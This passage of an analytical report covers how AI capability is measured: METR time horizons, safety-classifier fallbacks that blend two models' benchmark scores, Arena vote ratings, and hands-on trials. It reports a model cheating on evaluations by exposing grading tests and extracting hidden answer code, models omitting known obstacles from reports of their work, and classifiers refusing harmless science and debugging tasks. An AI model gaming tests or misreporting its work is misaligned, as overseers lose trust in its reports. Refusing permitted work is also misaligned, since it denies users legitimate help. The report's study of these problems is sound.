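In the middle row, surprisingly, better results on easy tasks lowered the 50% horizon by three hours. The formula gives a capable model very little chance of failing a very short task, so a few such failures flatten the fitted curve and move its midpoint toward longer tasks. The private-task result has a simpler cause, which is that Opus 4.6 did extremely well on a handful of public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

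The expected success rate on a four-hour task varies much less than the headline horizon does, because METR has more data at that length. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its current suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. No task is longer than 30 hours, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

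The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of METR's own estimates fall within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example from HCAST, one of the task collections METR uses. METR's data list the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. METR's rough correction for this kind of noise would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%.

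Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed are a very small and biased sample. Both objections are partly valid when someone quotes a horizon in hours. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that its contractors know less about a task than an employee who does similar work every day. The objections are weaker against the long-term trend, because timing people who are consistently too slow would lengthen every model's horizon by about the same proportion.

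### Scoring a model that cheats

Reward hacking had roughly doubled the first estimate of GPT-5.4's horizon. The problem was much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness. Its definition of cheating covers both exploiting bugs and using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

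METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

None of these treatments is neutral. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so marking the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with software engineering that it didn't do. Finding a hole in a test environment is a different skill, and arguably a more worrying one. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The cheating rate can also depend on how METR words its instructions, so the wording can affect the horizon.

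METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had given it.

On May 8, 2026, METR added the early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert found no later update in the log when it read METR's data on October 6. The tracker listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a published horizon, and METR advises against treating it as a complete record of the most capable models. METR is working on longer tasks, but until it has them, a missing or imprecise horizon is not evidence that a new model is no better than the last one.

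### What policymakers can read from the trends

These measures are best at showing the pace of progress. METR's original trend had the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019. In a list of limitations that METR (2026) published, one of the paper's main authors argues that this slope matters more than any single model's horizon. The tasks range over a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. If the latest horizon on a trend that long were wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time would change by less than a tenth.

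Claims about recent acceleration are less certain. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart in 2025, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, or 2.4 doublings. A twofold error in either horizon would change the number of doublings by about 40%. METR's revision of its tasks in January 2026 had effects of this size, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowering that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. It also shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Progress has probably sped up, since both sets of tasks suggest it, but a policy shouldn't depend on the exact doubling time.

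Ranks deserve less attention than they get. According to METR's list, it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best. Policymakers can still use the indexes to see which developers are near the front.

An analyst can also convert a gap in scores into a lag in time, such as how far Chinese developers trail American ones. If the best ECI score rises by 12 points a year, a model that is six points behind is about six months behind. If the gap is uncertain by three points either way, the lag could be anywhere from three to nine months. If open-weight developers have optimised for the benchmarks, the true lag is longer.

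A model's time horizon also varies far more across skills than a single trend line suggests. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. If that ratio still held, a model with a 12-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of only 7 to 18 minutes on screen-based tasks.

### Forecasts made from public results

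People who build these tests have also tried to predict later scores, and have tended to underestimate progress. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, horizons would have grown about 2.4-fold in the nine months after its paper, but they grew about sixfold. METR had noted in the paper that the trend might have accelerated since 2024.

On METR's long-run trend, the horizon would also reach one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours was 3.8 doublings short of that. Starting from Opus 4.6, the horizon would reach a month in the spring of 2028 even at the old rate, and around January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days. METR won't be able to tell which projection is right with a task suite that stops at 30 hours.

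A second forecast used a different kind of horizon, based on tasks that a model solves without writing out its reasoning. This ability matters for safety because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't catch what the model doesn't write down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes its authors' earlier prediction, based on data up to April 2026, that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now estimate that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra was close to the top of their test, but even the low end of their wider range, 8 minutes, exceeds their forecast for 2028. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics tasks.

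Two misses in the same direction are limited evidence, and neither forecast came from a broad panel of experts. Still, they suggest that planners should treat dates projected from these trends as more likely to be too late than too early. Longer forecasts depend even more on assumptions. In a model by the forecasting group AI Futures, changing the single parameter that controls how quickly horizon growth speeds up can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. METR notes that there is little data for setting this parameter.

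The same weakness affects METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR used the long-term trend as one reason to think the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That reasoning would make METR less likely to recognise a sudden jump if one occurred, and the time horizon could not show whether one had, because the suite has too few long tasks.

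## How safeguards change public test scores

A benchmark score or time horizon describes a model only if that model gave the answers. But another model often answered prompts sent to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026.

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the public version adds classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model), and the development of frontier AI. When a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 doesn't answer, but the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 may.

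Anthropic said at the launch that it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious to release the model sooner. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it also diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. A tester with a set of science questions would notice this at once, even though many customers never would.

### Where a blocked request goes

In Anthropic's web, desktop and phone apps, Opus 4.8 takes over automatically and the app tells the user. The API instead blocks the request and returns a reason. Developers can retry with another model or turn on automatic fallback in advance, and the response will record which model answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also falls back automatically, but it records the switch in a separate log. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, testers had to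 search those logs to learn which model's output they were scoring.

As another safeguard, Anthropic announced at launch that it would worsen Fable 5's answers to requests about building frontier models without telling the user, for instance by altering the prompt. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that does this misaligned. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that other critics feared the safeguard would prevent academics from benchmarking Fable 5. Anthropic reversed this policy the next evening and now openly sends these requests to Opus 4.8. Testers can count these visible fallbacks and correct for them, but they could not have distinguished hidden degradation from low ability.

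### The arithmetic of a blended score

When Opus 4.8 answers the blocked questions, the published score is a weighted sum of two models' results:

S = (1 − d) × F + d × O

The score is (1 − d) × F + d × O, where d is the share of tasks diverted, F is Fable 5's success rate on the tasks it answered, and O is Opus 4.8's success rate on the diverted ones. If the tester counts refusals as failures, the score is (1 − d) × F.

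Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release with fallback switched on. The model scored 64.9 on the Intelligence Index and took first place, with about 8% of tasks diverted. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the blended score was 53% and the diverted share 9%. Opus 4.8 had scored a little over seven points lower on the whole exam. If it got about 46% of the diverted questions right, Fable 5's own rate was:

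F = (53 − 0.09 × 46) / 0.91 ≈ 53.7%

If Fable 5 had scored at that rate on every question, it would have gained 0.7 of a point. The classifiers lowered the score only slightly here because they diverted few questions and the two models performed fairly similarly.

The effect was much larger on GPQA-Diamond. Vals AI, a company that tests models on public and private benchmarks, published Fable 5's results both ways. Fable 5 ranked second with a score of 93.18% with fallback, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The difference is d × O, so Opus 4.8 supplied 37.6 percentage points. Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions in Vals AI's test, and at most 44.4%, since it answered 55.56% correctly itself.

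Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists GPQA, two other broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 as the main benchmarks affected. The model refused about two fifths of the questions on a science exam, which a reader could not have learned from the overall index alone.

ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, is the extreme case. Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reported that Fable 5 refused every task and scored zero, yet topped the leaderboard. When d is 1, the blended score equals Opus 4.8's score, so a first place for Fable 5 could only have come from Opus 4.8's answers or from a run without the public safeguards.

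The figures for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, are harder to reconcile. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on diverted tasks and 22.0% overall. Solving the formula for d gives:

d = (22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) ≈ 0.15

The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which would make its overall pass rate 21.0%. But even allowing for rounding, the pass rates they reported imply that it refused only about 13% to 17%.

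The most likely explanation is that the two figures count different things. Fable 5 often switched to Opus 4.8 partway through a task, so the 35% may include tasks where Fable 5 had already done most of the work. If Fable 5 still passed those at its usual rate, and the 17.6% covers only tasks that Opus 4.8 mostly did, all the figures are consistent. The evaluators may also have counted refusals over repeated attempts, or given some tasks more weight. In each case, the refusal rate would be the wrong value for d.

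The discrepancy is only one point. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists 122 public tasks in the current version, so if the June version was about as large, one point is roughly one task. GPT-5.5's lead over Fable 5, 24.0% to 22.0%, could also easily be due to chance. The best models now pass about 45% of the current version.

### Private questions and data retention

ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Its semi-private tasks pass through the developer's API during testing, so ARC Prize requires every developer to agree not to keep any of the data. Anthropic requires all traffic on Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Some other evaluators withheld their private questions for the same reason.

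Anthropic says it needs the records to catch attacks spread over many requests and to find false alarms. It promises not to train on them, to log all human access, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. These promises address the most obvious worry about leaked questions, but a stored copy can still leak. ARC Prize's rule reduces the risk of a leak without removing it, because ARC Prize probably can't verify a promise of zero retention either, and it admits that some leakage is possible over time.

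ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, so the two organisations evidently reached some arrangement. The table has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5 or its September successor, Fable 5.1. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* attributes a figure of about 20% for "Fable-class" models to ARC Prize, but that is much weaker evidence than a listed result. The first Fable score on ARC-AGI-3 is Fable 5.2's 97.72%, from November.

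A retention rule gives testers a reason to avoid using private questions on the most capable models and to rely more on public questions, which are more likely to be contaminated.

### When the classifiers change

A government order took Fable 5 offline soon after its launch, and Anthropic brought it back in July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, had results from before the shutdown and after the return. Its software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, has one category for building and connecting systems and another for debugging from the records of running systems.

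*Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (Mercor, 2026) reports that the June version of Fable 5 scored 65.5% on APEX-SWE. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports 54.8% for the July version. Almost all of the drop came from debugging, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The building score fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. The June score had a margin of error of 6.2 points, so the 10.7-point drop is probably real.

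Mercor named the new classifier as the biggest change, because it flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. Results from another Mercor benchmark, APEX-Agents, which covers professional services, support this. Fable 5 scored 43.6% on it in June and 43.3% in July, so the model itself had probably not got worse.

The size of the fall is still surprising. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE. If the June run had no fallbacks and the diverted tasks were typical, the formula gives:

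d = (65.5 − 54.8) / (65.5 − 45.3) ≈ 0.53

Debugging makes up half of the score and accounts for nearly all of the loss, so the classifier would have had to divert almost every debugging task to explain the drop. That may have happened, but Opus 4.8 may also be weaker at debugging than its overall score suggests, or switching models mid-task may lower the score further.

The next change loosened the safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 7 that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, although it still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The change made a biology score from June out of date, even though the model had kept its name.

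Changes to the benchmark can affect scores in much the same way as changes to the classifiers. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Fable 5 at 62, down from 64.9, but it had changed the tests in its index, so the lower score is not evidence of stricter blocking. Fable 5.1 scored 66 in the same list, with fallback models writing about 4% of the output tokens. This percentage can't be compared with the 8% recorded in June, which was a share of tasks.

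Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports enough detail to separate the models' contributions. The fallback models were Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. The pass counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Passed by Fable 5.1 alone | Passed with fallback | Score with fallback | Score with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 211 of 244 (86%) | 16 of 23 (70%) | 85.02% | 79.03% |
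| SRE Bench | 28 of 67 (42%) | 32 of 195 (16%) | 22.90% | 10.69% |

SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. It resembles the debugging that suffered in Mercor's test. Three quarters of the SRE tasks needed a fallback model. Fable 5.1 scored 42% on the tasks it kept, much higher than the blended score of 22.90%. But the diverted tasks may have been harder, so 42% is not a fair estimate of its score on the full set.

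LatchBio, a bioinformatics company, ran Fable 5.1 through 10,552 attempts at its biology benchmarks on the day of release and found refusals across a wide range of biological work. On TxBench-PP, a therapeutics benchmark, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio thought Fable 5.1 reasoned better than Opus 5, and gave examples, but had difficulty measuring the improvement because the two models had answered different questions.

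The refusal rate also depended on the harness. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. It refused more often in Pi on every benchmark LatchBio tested, although Opus 5 had mostly refused more often in Claude Code. This may be partly because a classifier processes more than the question. Most refusals on biosecurity tasks came almost instantly, but on other tasks most came after the model had started work, typically after four commands. In 40% of these later refusals, the model had opened a type of data file common in cell biology. A harness affects which files and text a model reads while working, so it can plausibly affect when a classifier triggers.

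### Why biology and cybersecurity lose most

A fallback lowers a test score by the share of tasks diverted, multiplied by how much higher the blocked model would have scored on them than its replacement did. Both the share and the difference tend to be large in biology and cybersecurity, where Anthropic put its classifiers because Mythos-class models are so much more capable in those fields.

The system card reports that Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity skills such as developing exploits, while Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched off, the classifiers stopped it from making any progress on offensive tasks. A member of the public who tests Fable 5's hacking skills is therefore mostly testing Opus 4.8.

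In biology, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 does not cross its threshold for help with novel weapons, though it said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Outside checks would be most valuable in a close call like this, but outsiders can't do them with a product that refuses nearly every question on a biosecurity benchmark.

The classifiers also block a lot of harmless work, because the same knowledge is useful for both research and attacks. A pseudonymous tester, seconds0, tried 120 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them, and Opus 4.8's blocked none. Fable 5's safeguards blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 of 15 on virology, and none of the 15 on computer security. These rates are rough because there were so few questions per subject, but their order doesn't match how dangerous the subjects are likely to be.

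Cybersecurity results vary more with the kind of task. Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Endor Labs, a security company, saw none across 200 tasks in which Fable 5 had to fix vulnerabilities. Testers could therefore underestimate the safeguards if they use only defensive tasks, or mistake refusals for an inability to hack if they use only offensive ones.

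### Which score to publish

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that evaluators should report both a model's peak score and what a developer can count on in practice. This makes sense for buyers, because a company that wants an assistant for cell biology gains nothing from a capability it can't use in the product. Anyone with an account can also try to reproduce a score measured on the product, at least until Anthropic adjusts the classifiers.

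Customers don't all get the same product. When a safeguard blocks a question, app users get an answer from Opus 4.8, while developers using the default API settings get an error. Vals AI's GPQA-Diamond scores of 93.18% and 55.56% both accurately describe what some customers received.

The argument for measuring the model itself is that safeguards can fail. Anthropic concedes that a well-resourced state might have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Vetted partners already use the model with some safeguards lifted, and a rival could release a similarly capable model with weaker classifiers. In all these cases, officials need to know what the model itself can do, and a score that includes Opus 4.8's answers would be misleading.

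Only testers with special permission can switch the classifiers off, so the public has to take their results on trust. Vals AI's practice for Fable 5.1 is the best available for public leaderboards. The company reports the score with fallback, the score with refusals counted as failures, and, for the most affected benchmarks, the number of tasks diverted. Testers should also report the date and the harness.

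Readers can use those figures to calculate the range of scores Fable 5.1 could have earned if it had answered every task itself. The low end assumes it would have failed all the diverted tasks, and the high end assumes it would have passed them all. Its score would be between 79% and 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is narrow enough to be useful, and between 11% and 85% on SRE Bench.

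## Hands-on testing and preference votes

Benchmark scores measure how a model did on tasks someone else chose. Many people would rather judge a model by using it, for an hour or for a month of their own work. Others rely on votes in which many strangers compare two answers without knowing which models produced them.

### Impressions and trials

First impressions of a model are easy to form but not very reliable. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, Fox News' *ChatGPT's GPT-5.2 is here, and it feels rushed* reported that the two behaved almost identically in most of its tests. It also warned that answers to the same prompt can vary widely, so one brilliant or terrible answer is little evidence of how good a model is.

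Giving many models the same small task works better. Willison (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, at five levels of reasoning effort. He compared the results with those of three older OpenAI models and listed the price of each picture. Astra's pelicans were much better, and he found the comparison surprisingly useful. But one picture at each setting isn't enough to tell skill from luck, and a developer could train a model for such a well-known prompt.

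Practitioners test a model more thoroughly when they give it their real work. The test is most convincing if they give the old and new models the same job and decide beforehand what a good result would be. Microsoft's *Your work might not need the smartest model* (2026) suggests using leaderboards to choose candidates and then testing them on one's own tasks. Microsoft sells access to models, but its advice is sound.

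Two practitioners can still reach opposite verdicts on the same model. In *My GPT-6 Astra Review*, Shumer (2026) said he had made Astra his default for almost everything and praised its grasp of what he wanted. The newsletter Creator Economy complained that Astra ignored rules in its author's written instructions for producing a podcast, even after he had simplified them, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had followed them. The two probably tested different things. Shumer generally just asks for what he needs, which suits a model that fills in the gaps, while the podcast instructions required a model to keep to a fixed format.

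### How votes become a rating

Chatbot Arena, a public website that started in 2023, collects votes from anyone who enters a prompt. Two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site must then rank the models from these votes, even though most pairs of models have rarely or never been compared directly.

Counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength s and assumes that:

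P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. On the usual Elo scale, a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points. A 50-point lead therefore means a strength ratio of 10^(50/400), or about 1.33, and the expected win rate is:

1.33 / (1.33 + 1) ≈ 57%

So if one model leads another by 50 points, voters should still prefer the lower-ranked model's answer 43 times in 100. The last column below shows how many direct votes it takes for a lead of each size to equal its 95% margin of error, assuming no ties.

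| Lead in points | Expected win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | About 4,600 |
| 50 | 57.1% | About 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | About 50 |

The method assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C, even if voters have never compared A and C directly. Real models may not behave this way. One may write better code and another better letters, so their order depends on how many voters ask for code. The method also needs a chain of matches connecting all the models, and results that are a fair sample of what each model can do.

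Even a perfect rating would measure only what voters prefer. A voter who can't check two proofs will presumably choose the one that looks more convincing.

### Picking the best of 27

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about two million Arena votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that a few developers could enter several unreleased variants of a model under false names, compare their results, and publish only the best one. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. The paper found no private models from academic labs during the months it checked.

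This practice raises scores even when the variants are equally good, because each rating includes some luck and the developer keeps the variant with the highest rating. To show this, the team entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of roughly 11. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest-rated of 10 identical copies would on average score 17 points too high, and the highest-rated of 27 about 22 points too high.

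Real variants differ, so the gain from choosing among them should be larger. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a bigger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Their simulations are harder to use because they report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

Part of such a gain can be legitimate. If voters really prefer one variant and the developer releases it, customers get the model that earned the rating. The rating misleads people when luck raised it or when the model on the leaderboard differs from the one on sale. The Arena did not guarantee that the two were the same.

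Access to votes and prompts gives developers another advantage. By the paper's estimate, Google received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In an experiment, the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little, so the gain looks much more like learning the test than general progress. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raised the same worry about models that fit the formats and subjects popular on the site.

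Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which had a stake in the matter because it enters its own models and believed the Arena was showing them too rarely. The critics disclosed this, and also that they hadn't told the organisers about the identical copies. They accept that private testing has a proper use, since it lets the public try models still in development.

In December 2024, after Cohere's first questions, the organisers had published a policy promising to show models at consistent rates. The audit nevertheless found that a single model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34% of a day's contests, while one from the small company Reka appeared in at most 3.3%. Singh and colleagues asked the organisers to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants a developer can test at once, perhaps at three. They also wanted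 fairer rules for showing and removing models. Their data end in April 2025, so these figures may not describe the current leaderboard. Readers of any preference ranking can still ask how many versions the developer tried before publishing one.

### GPT-6.2 Astra: high scores and unhappy users

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, with strong benchmark results, including the first perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also claimed a record score on Agents' Last Exam, 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost.

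That comparison was slightly uneven. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reported that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used instead. Fable would have needed to score about 75 points higher on those nine tasks than on the rest to close the gap, so the exclusion is unlikely to explain Astra's lead. The lead might be due to chance, since 122 tasks is a small sample.

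The reception among users was much cooler. Every, a company that reviews AI models and builds software, gets early access to new models for what its staff call "vibe checks", according to Platformer. Every reported that nobody on its 30-person team loved the new Astra and that nobody who tried it switched back to it, as quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter, thezvi. It called the model a real step back for writing, though OpenAI had advertised writing that was "more direct and specific". Every also found the model's designs unvaried and said that it stopped too soon when asked to build a complete application.

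Every's September review of the previous version, *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, praised writing, consulting work and designs that the staff wanted to keep, so Every doesn't dislike OpenAI's models as a rule. But the 30 colleagues share tools, habits and a line of work, so they are not independent testers, and the quoted verdict doesn't include how many people tried the model.

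Most of the other feedback Mowshowitz received was also negative, but people with hard technical problems were often delighted. One user said that Astra had finished a mathematics project after two months of work with Claude Opus 5.5. Another praised its proofs. Mowshowitz doesn't say whether any of these users are professional mathematicians.

The most detailed praise came from Rybin (2026), a practitioner in optimisation, the search for the best solution under given constraints. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, he took open problems from public collections and asked Astra to find and prove the best bounds it could. In a minimisation problem, any valid solution gives an upper bound and a proof gives a lower bound. When the two are equal, the solution is optimal. Astra worked alone for about 30 minutes per problem, and Rybin reports that it beat all the existing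 software. He chose the problems himself and let the model search the internet, and a few of the answers were already in the literature. Other people can still verify the bounds without relying on his judgement.

One of his experiments also suggests what the unhappy users may have run into. Rybin gave Astra an image-recognition network and asked it to minimise a formula that measures the network's error on its training images. Astra lowered the error, and the network got every training image right. On new images, it was only about 70% accurate, against 85% for an ordinary baseline. People who train such networks nearly always want them to work on new images, but Rybin didn't mention new images in his request.

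Benchmarks usually state the goal, but in everyday work the model often has to infer it. A model can therefore get better at reaching stated goals without getting better at guessing unstated ones, and it may even get worse. Mowshowitz describes this as very high intelligence with very low wisdom. Several of his correspondents worked around the problem by talking to Claude and having it pass narrow jobs to Astra. This fits the explanation well, since Astra then receives a clear goal from Claude.

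Unreliable reports from the model would widen the gap further. OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the 6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they described their work. A benchmark that grades only the finished file would miss these omissions, which users would notice when they discovered the obstacles later.

On one benchmark of professional work, Astra scored 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best, partly because it asked for permission before acting and protected personal data. That looks like good judgment, but pausing for permission might earn marks in an insurance task and annoy someone who wants a finished app.

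The high scores were also little evidence that Astra was dramatically better than rival models. Epoch AI's capabilities index put Astra level with Fable 5.2, and Artificial Analysis still had Fable ahead at its maximum setting. Astra's clearer advantage was its lower price. A team already happy with Claude that cared more about prose than cost had little reason to switch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded at the launch that the company had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with".

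### A trial with expert judges

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) designed a much more demanding hands-on test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The researchers who had spent months on each question then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

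Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had five days, $3,000 of API credit and further credit for computing. It could search the web, run experiments, delegate work to other agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

The agents did the engineering well, surveying the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments without help. The team had asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Eleven answered a question about whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, and nine expected that they would.

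The agents' two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, much like those of the human researchers, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other submitted its final draft with 59% of its API budget unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work.

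The sample is only two papers, and the graders were hardly neutral. They were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. But some of the evidence doesn't depend on their judgment. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have led to rejection, and the agents' own final reviews also rated them below acceptance. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's harness, nearly all the same failures appeared.

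Developers have since released stronger models, so the grades don't show what today's agents could do with the same questions. Any group with an unpublished paper can run the same test on a newer model, but the test takes a lot of expert time, which is why there were only two papers.

If software could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could train models against its judgments and improve them quickly. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, but this doesn't show that it can tell the difference, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record.

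### What direct use finds, and how it misleads

The failures in this trial were errors of judgment, such as giving up on an idea too early. A benchmark can easily miss these errors because its author has already decided which question to answer and when the work is finished.

People who use a model also find jobs for it that benchmark designers hadn't thought of. In *Joy & Curiosity #99*, the programmer Ball describes asking a coding agent for irrefutable proof that its new feature worked. About half an hour later, he had a 47-second video of the agent clicking through the whole application. He argues that benchmark numbers don't capture the change he noticed with Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A single anecdote can't show how often the agent would succeed, but it shows that the task is possible, and someone can then build a proper test for it.

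Failures are harder to interpret. If a person can't get a model to do something, the model may be incapable of it or the person may have asked badly. Experience with earlier models can even make testing harder. Under the headline "Sometimes You Have to Delete Everything", Every (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 5 kept conflicting with the setups Every's staff had built for earlier Claude models. Every also wrote that release candidates changed during the testing, so some early impressions may have been of a version Anthropic never sold.

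Public reactions also come only from people who chose to post them, who may not represent all users. Suppose that 80% of a model's users are satisfied, but only 2% of them post about it, while 20% of the dissatisfied users do. Then only 29% of the posts will be favourable. Enthusiasm can also make reactions too favourable, especially among reviewers whose audience comes for news of breakthroughs. Replies to a newsletter are therefore useful for learning what kinds of problem exist, but they don't reliably show how common those problems are.

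Many people have never used the model they have an opinion about. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* reported that subscribers to ChatGPT's Free and Go plans did not appear to be getting it. A legislator who tried the free app that week and found it unimpressive would have been judging a weaker model. GPT-6.2 Astra was available for $20 a month, which is cheap for a professional but enough to put off someone who is only curious.

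Even paying customers may not know what has changed in a product since last week. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had become the default for every ChatGPT user, yet Fox News remarked that people were already using it whether they realised it or not. Smaller changes can happen without notice. One user told thezvi that GPT-6.2 Astra had been basically unusable for mathematics, because it flatly refused his requests, until a simple update made it good. He couldn't tell whether OpenAI had altered the model, its instructions or its filters. Every's verdict and the user's later praise may therefore describe somewhat different products under the same name.

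Testers using the API can request a pinned version of a model, but app users cannot. App users can instead save a set of prompts with dated answers and rerun each prompt several times every few weeks. A sudden change in the answers to most of the prompts would be reasonable evidence of an update, though it would not show what the developer had changed.

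## Tests of models with open weights

A tester who uses an app or an API depends on the developer, who can change the model, filter its answers or retire it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can run the model themselves. Government institutes have done this to test the best open models, most of which are Chinese, and to try to measure how far these models trail closed ones.

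### What published weights allow

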